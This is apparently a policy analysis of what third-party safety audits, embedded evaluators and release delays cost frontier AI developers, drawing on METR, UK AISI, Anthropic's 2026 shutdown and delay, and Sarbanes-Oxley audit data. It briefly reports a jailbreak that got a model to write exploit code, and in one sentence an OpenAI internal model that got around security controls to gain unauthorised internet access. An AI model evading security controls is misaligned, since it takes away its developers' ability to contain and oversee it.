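METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Developers do give it free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and METR calls the amount "significant". These tokens cost a developer less than their list price, because the developer pays only to run the model.

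METR had three main lines of work at the end of 2025, including risk assessment, and said that each could use about $5 million in 2026. That year it carried out two rounds of risk assessment across developers, reviewed two Anthropic risk reports and evaluated at least two new models. If those six projects had used the full $5 million for risk assessment, they would have cost about $800,000 each. This figure is rough because the $5 million was what METR hoped to raise and the projects differed greatly in size.

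Another estimate comes from the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so the 2025–26 budget comes to at most £660,000 for each of them, including computing power, offices and research unrelated to any particular release. At that rate, five people working for the EU code's 20 business days would cost about £300,000, or roughly $400,000. A developer with four major releases a year would need about $1.6 million of such work annually.

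Apollo may become a better source of market prices. In January 2026 it announced that it was turning from a nonprofit into a for-profit public benefit corporation, because demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a charity (Apollo Research, 2026). The announcement gives no fees. Apollo is also building tools to monitor AI agents and hopes to sell them to frontier developers. It may then have to judge whether its own tools work when it audits those customers, which could rule it out of some audits.

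Developers also support testing through grants. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has over $10 million for research and independent evaluations, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. Spread over three years, the whole fund would pay for about eight tests a year at $400,000 each.

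Computing power could become a larger expense than staff. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year. Reasoning models perform better when the user spends more computing power on each answer, so a cheap test can miss abilities that an expensive one would reveal. Cottier reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so a result that costs $9,000 today might cost between $10 and $1,000 next year. An assessor who wants to warn people about an ability a year before it becomes that cheap has to test for it at today's price.

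Assessors can save money by repeating only some of a developer's tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that a full replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues estimate what audits would cost at each of their four AI Assurance Levels. Following a single claim through the levels shows why the price rises. One such claim is a developer's statement that it tests every model for the ability to help with biological weapons before anyone uses it.

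At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. The auditor tests several versions of the model, reads a limited set of internal documents and may interview staff about who is responsible for what. This can show that the model is dangerous or that the documents contradict the company's policy, but not whether the company has other, untested models, because the auditor relies on the company's own account of what exists. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, which is close to the estimate from the British institute's budget.

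A Level 2 audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. The auditor now repeats some of the company's tests, reads the records of release decisions, interviews employees in several departments, and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. Most of the extra money pays for people to read the records and compare them with what employees say. An auditor at this level could discover that the company skipped the biological tests for one of the models in the sample, but could miss a model the company had hidden.

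At level 3, the auditors stay for years and can examine anything. They track how the company uses its computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. At level 4, the auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams inspect data centres at short notice, take some chips apart to look for tampering and use logs that the company cannot secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues have arms control agreements in mind here. They think either level could cost several million dollars a year.

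They attach "very high uncertainty" to all these figures, and the estimate for level 4 looks low. At the British institute's cost per head, several million dollars would pay for about ten people, who would have to inspect every data centre of a company with tens of billions in revenue. The equipment does not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

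They also want developers to give auditors technical support and enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them. They do not estimate what either would cost. Automation could make audits cheaper, but they expect that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the danger from a missed fault grows.

### Internal auditors

A developer could also employ its own auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of different kinds of internal audit. Audits of models cost the most because they need scarce specialists and must be repeated often. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release, cost the least and stay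 valid the longest.

Signatories to the EU code are expected to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that they manage the largest risks adequately, but the code does not specify who must do the checking. Five internal auditors at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, more than the starting price of a level 2 audit. They could reduce an outside auditor's hours by keeping the evidence in order, and they would lower the risk of leaks, but they cannot replace the outside auditor Illinois requires. Gomez and colleagues also note that many developers already include outside model tests in their release process, so a formal audit of the same tests would add less than its full cost.

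### Three possible yearly bills

The three cases below are rough estimates of the direct cost, based on these figures. They all assume that an employee costs the developer $1 million a year, including shares.

- The low bill covers a simple compliance audit. The auditor charges $500,000 and employees spend half a person-year on it.
- The middle bill covers a thorough audit for $2 million and outside tests of four releases at $500,000 each. Employees spend four person-years on them, and the developer provides $2 million of computing power.
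- The high bill covers assessors who work inside the company all year and charge $10 million. Employees spend 30 person-years helping them, and the developer spends $60 million on computing power and secure facilities. This is deliberately far above the estimates of Brundage and colleagues.

Anthropic's revenue was reported at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate, and its shares were worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of their first day of trading. The table compares Anthropic with a developer whose yearly revenue is just over $500 million, the Illinois threshold. If investors value the smaller company at 26 times its revenue, as they did Anthropic, it is worth $13 billion. The table treats each bill as a cost that recurs forever, with a cost of capital of 10 percent. Anthropic pays tax at 25 percent, while the smaller developer has no taxable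 profit and bears the whole bill.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees | $0.5 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Employees' time | $0.5 million | $4 million | $30 million |
| Computing power and facilities | None | $2 million | $60 million |
| Yearly bill | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Anthropic: share of revenue | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| Anthropic: loss of value | $7.5 million | $75 million | $750 million |
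| Anthropic: share of market value | 0.0004% | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| Smaller developer: share of revenue | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Smaller developer: loss of value | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Smaller developer: share of market value | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

The conclusion for Anthropic does not depend much on the assumptions. If the audit bill grew by 5 percent a year, the loss of value would double, but even in the high case it would be less than 0.1 percent of the company's market value. A constant bill would have to reach $2.3 billion a year, more than 20 times the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, to lower that value by 1 percent. Anthropic already bears part of this cost, because it gives outside assessors access and computing power.

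The smaller developer could easily afford the low bill, but the high one would take a fifth of its revenue. It would probably never face a bill that large, since it has fewer models to examine and the FRONTIER Act would reserve continuous assessment for much larger companies. However, California's Assure Act has a lower threshold and could place evaluators inside a company of this size. Whether the company could afford that would depend on how many evaluators the state sent and how much help they needed.

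### Why the bill could exceed the fee

Few people can do this work. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, though it may omit some. Auditing ten developers with five auditors each for three months would take 12.5 person-years, which existing organizations might manage. Embedding ten evaluators at each developer all year would take 100 people, about as many as the UK AI Security Institute's entire technical staff.

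Independence rules reduce the supply further. Many experts own shares in frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues would not let them lead audits of those companies. In other industries, people often question an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor needs at least seven clients to stay within 15 percent, and there may be barely that many frontier developers. A large accounting firm could meet the limit easily but would have to hire AI specialists or subcontract the testing. Auditors might also refuse the riskiest models, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn from the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors and protecting auditors who act in good faith from some lawsuits.

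Even so, scarcity alone would not make audits expensive for a company like Anthropic. If fees rose tenfold in the middle case, the yearly bill would rise from $10 million to $46 million. The smaller developer's bill would rise from 2 to 9 percent of revenue.

Security is a harder problem, because deeper audits bring outsiders closer to a model's weights and other trade secrets. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Apollo Research says that closely inspecting how a developer trains its models requires access to "some of the most sensitive IP in the world". If a theft would cost a developer $4 billion and the auditors' access raised its yearly probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $4 million a year, as much as all the auditors' fees in the middle case.

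Homewood and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk, though not eliminate it, by copying precautions from other industries. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on computers the developer monitors. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Such rules make leaks less likely but also prevent an assessor from moving people freely between projects. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the British institute have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the tests from the developer, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

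The time of the developer's own researchers may cost the most. In the high case, the researchers' pay alone is three times the cost of the auditors. A company expects its researchers' work to be worth more than their pay, so it loses more than their pay when they spend time answering auditors' questions. An undated wiki page, *Apollo Research*, contains a guess that safety testing would add about a thousandth to the cost of training a large model. People at AI companies told its author that most of the cost would come from complexity. That is hearsay, but it fits the arithmetic here.

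Apollo Research argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, because some recent incidents began long before there was a finished model to test. Evaluators with that access would need help from the people who train the models, often while they were preparing a release. The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections earns about $11 million a day after tax from its current model. If an audit delayed the next model by one day and the sales went to rivals, the delay would cost more than the middle bill.

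## What delayed and restricted AI releases cost Anthropic in 2026

No mandatory audit has delayed a frontier model yet, but two events at Anthropic in 2026 are close comparisons. In June the federal government forced the company's two newest models off the market for almost three weeks. In November the company chose to postpone training its next model. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of either event, so outsiders have to estimate it from the company's revenue.

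### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had heavy safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them.

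On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other models already on sale could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

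Some customers got access back sooner than others. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the order on Mythos. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after about 19 days offline. Fable took longer to return to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout.

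To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers and significant computing power. These remediation and direct costs continue after the shutdown.

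The government had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled export. Mayer Brown notes that officials had also long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could last longer than this shutdown but would normally come with notice.

In late February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On 27 August, a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic lost military business because of the label, but the label did not stop it from releasing models to anyone else, so that loss is a poor guide to the cost of a delay.

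### What the shutdown cost

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in June, which is about $129 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. But Anthropic lost only a small part of this, because Fable had been on sale for three days and most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before.

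Anthropic lost the extra profit that Fable would have earned. AInauten's *Anthropic's Mythos mess is only getting worse* reports that Mythos cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model, for each unit of text a customer sends. If customers had moved a quarter of their spending to the new models and bought the same amount of work at double the price, revenue would have been 25 percent higher. If half of that extra revenue had gone on computing power and other running costs, and a quarter of the remainder on tax, the new models would have added $12 million a day to profit. Nineteen days without them would then have cost Anthropic about $230 million, or 0.02 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May.

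The shutdown may have reduced Anthropic's value more by showing that the government could impose one than through lost profit. FutureSearch, which forecasts with financial models, estimated what the company might be worth 90 days later. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after the ban ended, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. If the pessimistic scenario had a one in ten chance, the $93 billion difference would amount to an expected loss of about $9 billion, 40 times the lost profit. These figures come from one forecaster's model and are not market prices, since Anthropic had not yet listed its shares. But a gap that large makes sense only if the scenario included something much worse than 19 days of lost sales, such as a long ban or the permanent loss of foreign customers.

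Foreign customers had reason to worry. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected the two sides to settle quickly and then clash again within weeks. Linthicum thought customers abroad might gradually switch to local suppliers, though Europe had no real alternative.

One of Fable's safeguards may also have reduced sales after the model came back. To catch jailbreaks, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, and it admits that this has "real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists the policy, unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI among the reasons revenue grew by "only" 45 percent in the third quarter. No one has measured how much each contributed. If the policy reduced growth by just one percentage point, Anthropic lost about $116 million of revenue that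 quarter.

### The delays Anthropic chose in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

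Amodei also announced that, after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. This is a trial of a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, that he wants Congress to impose on every developer. The 14-day wait does not stop Anthropic from selling the model during that time.

Anthropic is also keeping new frontier models off general sale until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, and some launches are late as a result. This pause could cost more in the short run than the pretraining delay, because it holds back models closer to earning money. Pretraining comes months before a model goes on sale, so the six-week delay will not affect revenue for some time, and engineers might make up part of the lost time later.

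The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the year. At the $1 million a year per employee assumed earlier, their pay comes to at least $100 million a year, as much as the highest audit bill estimated above. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so its loss is whatever they would have added to its models.

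Amodei gave no dollar figure for the delay, but he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase almost half of its lead.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was itself a sacrifice. Outsiders cannot settle this without the original training schedule, which an embedded evaluator could see. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or much of its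 lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it does so only sometimes.

### The cost of 14, 60 and 90 days

A mandatory audit that delayed Anthropic's next release would cost the company all its revenue for that period only if it had nothing else to sell. That loss would be $16.4 billion for a 90-day delay, based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $183 million a day over 92 days.

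The estimate below uses the same assumptions as the one for the June shutdown. The new model would raise revenue by 25 percent, or $46 million a day. Half of that would remain after running costs, leaving $17 million a day after tax. The estimate doesn't use Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, which was 11 percent, because that margin also subtracts research spending, which a late release doesn't reduce.

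If rivals have to wait too, and customers only postpone, rather than cancel, the work they had planned for the new model, Anthropic loses only the return it would have earned on the postponed profit. The model's extra profit is $6.2 billion a year, so at a 10 percent annual return, a 60-day delay would cost about $100 million (0.10 × 60/365 × $6.2 billion).

If rivals go ahead, Anthropic loses the whole $17 million a day, and some existing customers leave. Suppose every 30 days of delay drives away customers who bring in 2 percent of its revenue, and they stay away for a year. Losing 1 percent of revenue for a year costs Anthropic $250 million in after-tax profit. A 60-day delay therefore costs it $1 billion in extra profit that the new model would have earned and another $1 billion from customers who left.

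| Length of delay | All revenue in the period | Loss if rivals wait too | Loss if rivals take customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $2.6 billion | $24 million | $0.5 billion |
| 60 days | $11.0 billion | $100 million | $2.0 billion |
| 90 days | $16.4 billion | $150 million | $3.0 billion |

The largest loss, $3 billion, is 0.17 percent of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. If the new model would have raised revenue by 45 percent instead of 25, the loss would be $4.3 billion, or about 0.25 percent. If Anthropic released one such model a year and every one came out 90 days late while rivals released theirs on time, the company would lose about $30 billion of value, or 1.7 percent.

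A delay still costs far more than the auditors do. If Anthropic delays a release and its rivals don't, it loses as much in a little over two days as the highest audit bill would cost its shareholders in a year.

The 14-day research limit needs a different calculation, because Anthropic can sell the model in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes research a times as fast as the old one. Researchers who wait d days to use it delay the next model by

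d × (1 − 1/a) days.

If the new model speeds research up by 20 percent, a 14-day wait delays its successor by just over two days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days, which would cost $240 million at the rate in the table's last column. At that speed, a 90-day wait would delay the successor by 45 days and cost about $1.5 billion. Such a limit costs more as AI gets better at AI research, which also increases the danger the limit is meant to control.

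### Waiting alone or with competitors

In the table, a delay costs Anthropic about 20 times as much when it waits alone as when every developer waits. That overstates the advantage of an industry-wide rule, because customers will not postpone all of their work. A company that needs software in July will write it with an older model and won't pay for the same work again in September. If customers postponed none of their work, a 60-day delay for everyone would cost Anthropic $1 billion, half as much as waiting alone. The true saving probably lies between these two estimates.

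The saving arises because much of a new model's value to its developer comes from being better than competitors' models. When every developer waits, their relative positions stay the same and customers have no reason to switch. This helps explain why a company might ask for a law that would slow it down. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Anthropic announced the six-week delay a month later, so it was willing to slow down somewhat on its own.

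OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If the six-week delay carries through to the release date, Anthropic's loss would be about $70 million if its rivals were equally late and $1.4 billion if they were not. Its rivals were partly held back, so the loss would probably be somewhere in between.

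Even a federal law would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each generation of American models added another 90-day delay and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. American developers would then face the higher cost of a delay their competitors don't share, at least in countries where customers can choose Chinese models.

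### Whether delay is the main cost

The table assumes that a model earns its profit evenly over a year. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If a model earned 60 percent of its extra profit in its first 90 days, missing those days would cost Anthropic $3.7 billion, compared with $1.5 billion if the profit were spread evenly. Lost customers would add to both figures. Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and must pay for it whether or not its best model is on sale. It could use the idle chips for older models or safety research, but that would probably earn less.

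Delays can also accumulate when each model helps to build the next, because a late model slows work on its successor and a rival that didn't wait can pull further ahead with every generation. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has crossed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The table doesn't include this effect, so its last column may be too low.

Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot because of an earlier delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic still became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so losing a lead need not be permanent.

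Much of the delay may also be avoidable. Outside testers can look for jailbreaks while engineers finish the product, as the British and American governments and several private groups did in the weeks before Fable's launch. Anthropic released Fable with a very broad filter on biology questions and narrowed it afterwards. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, by Anthropic's account. Computer security is an exception, because a company needs it in place before training a model that thieves would want. That is why Anthropic delayed pretraining as well as the release.

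Skipping safety tests can also stop sales if it leads to a shutdown later. If each day off the market costs the same, a test that delays a release by 14 days pays for itself when it lowers the chance of a 60-day shutdown by at least 23 percentage points (14/60), which few tests could do. If most of the testing runs alongside development and delays the release by only two days, a reduction of about 3 points is enough. The required reduction is smaller still if an accident would take all of a company's models off the market or lead to large lawsuits.

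But June's events weaken this argument for audits. Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government stopped the model anyway because of a much narrower jailbreak. Outside testing protects a developer from this kind of shutdown only if the officials who can order one have agreed beforehand which flaws justify it.

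## Sarbanes-Oxley: the cost of auditing financial controls and how shares reacted

Since 2004, large American companies have had to buy a yearly audit of their financial controls that resembles the audit Illinois will require of AI developers. Congress created the financial audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Researchers have had two decades to measure what these audits cost and how investors respond to them.

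Section 404 of the act concerns internal controls, the routines that keep errors and theft out of a company's accounts, such as a rule that two employees must sign for a large payment. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the section's two main parts. Under 404(a), the managers of every listed company must assess its controls each year and publish their conclusion. Under 404(b), the outside auditor of a larger company must also test the controls and publish an opinion on them. Managers may not call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed.

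### Similarities to the Illinois audit

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, explains that a 1977 law already required companies to have reasonable controls, and Section 404 only forced them to disclose the weak ones. Section 404 did not specify which controls to have, and a company may disclose a weakness without fixing it. Any pressure to fix it comes from investors and lawsuits.

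The Illinois law works much the same way, since the developer writes its own safety framework and may stay in business after a bad report. Both laws also require audits of a company's procedures, and the quality of those procedures doesn't always match the outcome. Cunningham (2025), a critic of Section 404, told Congress that a company's accounts can be accurate even if its controls are weak, and false even if they are strong.

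The accounting auditor has to test whether the controls are well designed as well as whether employees follow them, so a company can't pass by setting itself easy rules. Testing the design is closer to the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment than to the Illinois audit.

### The official estimate and the bill

In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, estimated that the managers' assessment would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year, not counting the auditor. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, companies with average revenue of about $5 billion reported an average total first-year cost of $4.4 million.

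A later survey, which GAO cites, gives a breakdown. It covers roughly the financial years 2007 and 2008 and has 1,454 respondents.

| Yearly cost of Section 404 | Average |
|---|---|
| Auditor's fee for testing controls | $676,000 |
| Company's own staff | $434,000 |
| Outside consultants | $208,000 |
| Other | $83,000 |
| Total | $1.4 million |

Without the auditor's fee, the total is $725,000, eight times the official estimate. Companies that found the rules burdensome may have been more likely to answer, so the true average could be lower, but probably not by a factor of eight.

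The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the act created to set rules for auditors and inspect their work, issued the first auditing standard in 2004. That standard added to the cost by requiring elaborate walk-throughs of each process. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the largest risks, combine the work with the ordinary audit of the accounts and rely on checks that others had done. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told Congress that costs would fall, Accounting Today reported, and this time the official forecast was right. Most companies in a large SEC survey said the changes had been economically meaningful, with savings of 25 percent or more a year, according to Coates and Srinivasan.

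People disagree about whether costs have risen since then. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, Coates (2025), a Harvard law professor who has worked for the SEC and advised the PCAOB, says that audit fees stayed nearly flat from 2012 to 2021 after inflation. Auditors and finance executives told GAO that costs had risen. At one company, the hours auditors spent testing controls grew from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. A member of the company's audit committee blamed PCAOB inspectors, who check the auditors' files and ask for more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their inspections were consistent.

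Both sides could be right, since an auditor who fears criticism from an inspector will do more work under the same standard. The price of an AI audit could therefore depend as much on who reviews the auditors as on the law's text. Illinois has not set up a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors. That should keep fees down, but it also makes it easier for an auditor to do too little work.

Company reports don't show what Section 404(b) currently costs, because auditors charge a single fee for auditing the accounts and the controls. GAO therefore looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption from the control audit between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the first year they needed the control audit. Fees had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies had their auditors start early, and they rose by another $47,000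 the year after.

These companies were growing, and a bigger company pays more for any audit. After accounting for revenue, GAO found that companies paid 19 percent more without the exemption than with it. The sample was small, and GAO doesn't claim that it represents all listed companies. Still, an earlier study found that fees rose by more than 50 percent when companies lost the exemption between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent at companies that had never had it. The extra cost seems to have fallen a good deal as auditors and companies learned how to do the audit.

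### Small companies and the size threshold

Compliance costs grow with a company, but more slowly than its revenue. An earlier GAO report found that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, Fox News reported. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on the internal work. Those above $10 billion spent an average of about $1.8 million, which is about 0.018 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion.

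Arcutis, a smaller company founded in 2016 that makes skin treatments, had spent $11 million on Section 404(b) by 2025, its chief executive told Congress that year. He said the requirement had roughly doubled its auditor's fees, according to Thomson Reuters. Arcutis also paid about half a million dollars a year for outside help with its controls. These figures come from a company that wanted the rule relaxed, but another biotechnology company told GAO it expected a similar increase, with audit fees doubling from $500,000 to $1 million and internal costs rising by $400,000.

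Complaints like these led regulators and then Congress to exempt small companies from the outside audit. The main exemption covers companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold) below $75 million. Companies with a float of up to $700 million are also exempt if their revenue is below $100 million. Since 2012, most newly listed companies with revenue below a limit (now $1.235 billion) have been exempt for up to five years.

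A threshold gives companies a reason to stay small, and researchers can use their behaviour to estimate the cost of the rule. Suppose a company would otherwise have a float of $77 million but holds it at $74 million, for example by borrowing instead of selling shares. Its managers must think that crossing the threshold would cost more than the extra shares are worth. If many companies do this, there will be unusually many just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Columbia Business School explains that researchers can compare this pattern with the spread of company sizes before the rule existed and infer how much managers would give up to avoid it. Economists call this a bunching estimate.

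Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found such bunching at three regulatory thresholds. They estimated that the least expensive of the three rules costs a company 1.2 percent of its market value, or $900,000 for a company worth $75 million. A 2022 version of the paper estimated that various disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its value. Those rules cover much more than the control audit, yet their cost explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

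Bunching estimates include costs that don't appear on invoices, such as managers' time, but they also reflect managers' private reasons for avoiding scrutiny. A chief executive who dislikes having an auditor check expense claims may keep the company small even if shareholders would gain from the audit. The estimates are therefore better evidence of what managers would pay to avoid a rule than of what the rule costs shareholders.

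Most of the thresholds for frontier developers would be harder to avoid. A developer that could take in $600 million a year would have to give up more than $100 million of it to stay below the Illinois limit of $500 million and avoid an audit that would probably cost $1 million to $10 million. Stopping a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations would cost less, if the resulting model were good enough to sell. A company close to the FRONTIER Act's higher limits, where the adequacy assessment begins, might be tempted to postpone some spending, but a fast-growing company could do so only for a short time.

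The SEC has proposed changes that would exempt about 60 percent of the companies that now need the Section 404(b) control audit, according to the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body. Newly listed companies of any size would also be exempt for at least their first five years. If the SEC adopts this rule and applies it to companies that have already listed, Anthropic could go without an outside audit of its financial controls until late 2031, more than three years after Illinois starts requiring audits of the company's safety framework.

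### How shares moved when Congress passed the act

If investors thought in 2002 that the act would cost companies more than it was worth, share prices should have fallen as its passage became more likely. Zhang (2007), in *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, tested this with an event study. Because the act applied to nearly the whole American market, Zhang used foreign companies that did not trade in the United States as the benchmark. Around the main legislative events, American shares did significantly worse than this benchmark predicted, and Zhang concluded that the act imposed significant costs on companies. An early version of the paper put the loss in market value at about $1.4 trillion.

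Leuz (2007), in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, praised the study's care but argued that several of its main findings may have had other causes. The timing makes this plausible. WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting in late June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, and President George W. Bush signed the act on 30 July. News of fraud at American companies probably hurt American shares more than foreign ones, so comparing the two would not remove its effect. The same news made Congress more likely to act. Share prices could therefore have fallen as a strict law became more likely, even if investors had welcomed the law.

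The size of the estimated loss, $1.4 trillion, is another reason for doubt. If 5,000 companies each paid $1.4 million a year forever, the total would be $7 billion a year. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, that has a present value of $70 billion before tax, a twentieth of the estimated loss. The act had other provisions, including limits on the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, and it exposed executives to more legal risk. Investors might also have feared that companies would become too cautious. But to explain the rest of the loss, these indirect costs would have had to be about 19 times the direct ones, and Coates and Srinivasan found the research on lost risk-taking inconclusive.

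*The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior* covers the same months but reports the opposite result, with positive abnormal returns when events made the act more likely to pass and negative ones when they made it less likely. A review of the early research, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Five Years On*, attributes such mixed results mainly to other news and to the choice of dates. Adding more companies to the sample helps little, because thousands of shares that all respond to the same few announcements provide not much more evidence than one share index.

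Researchers learn more by comparing companies with each other, because news that affects the whole market then cancels out. Chhaochharia and Grinstein, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, sorted companies by how closely they already met the new 2002 governance rules. Large companies that would have to change a lot earned positive abnormal returns, while small companies in the same position earned negative ones. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* found that companies whose executives or other insiders lobbied against strict disclosure rules returned about 10 percent more than less affected companies in the four and a half months before the act passed. Investors may have expected the law to restrain managers who had something to lose from disclosure. But over such a long period, the two groups' returns could also have diverged for reasons unrelated to the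 law.

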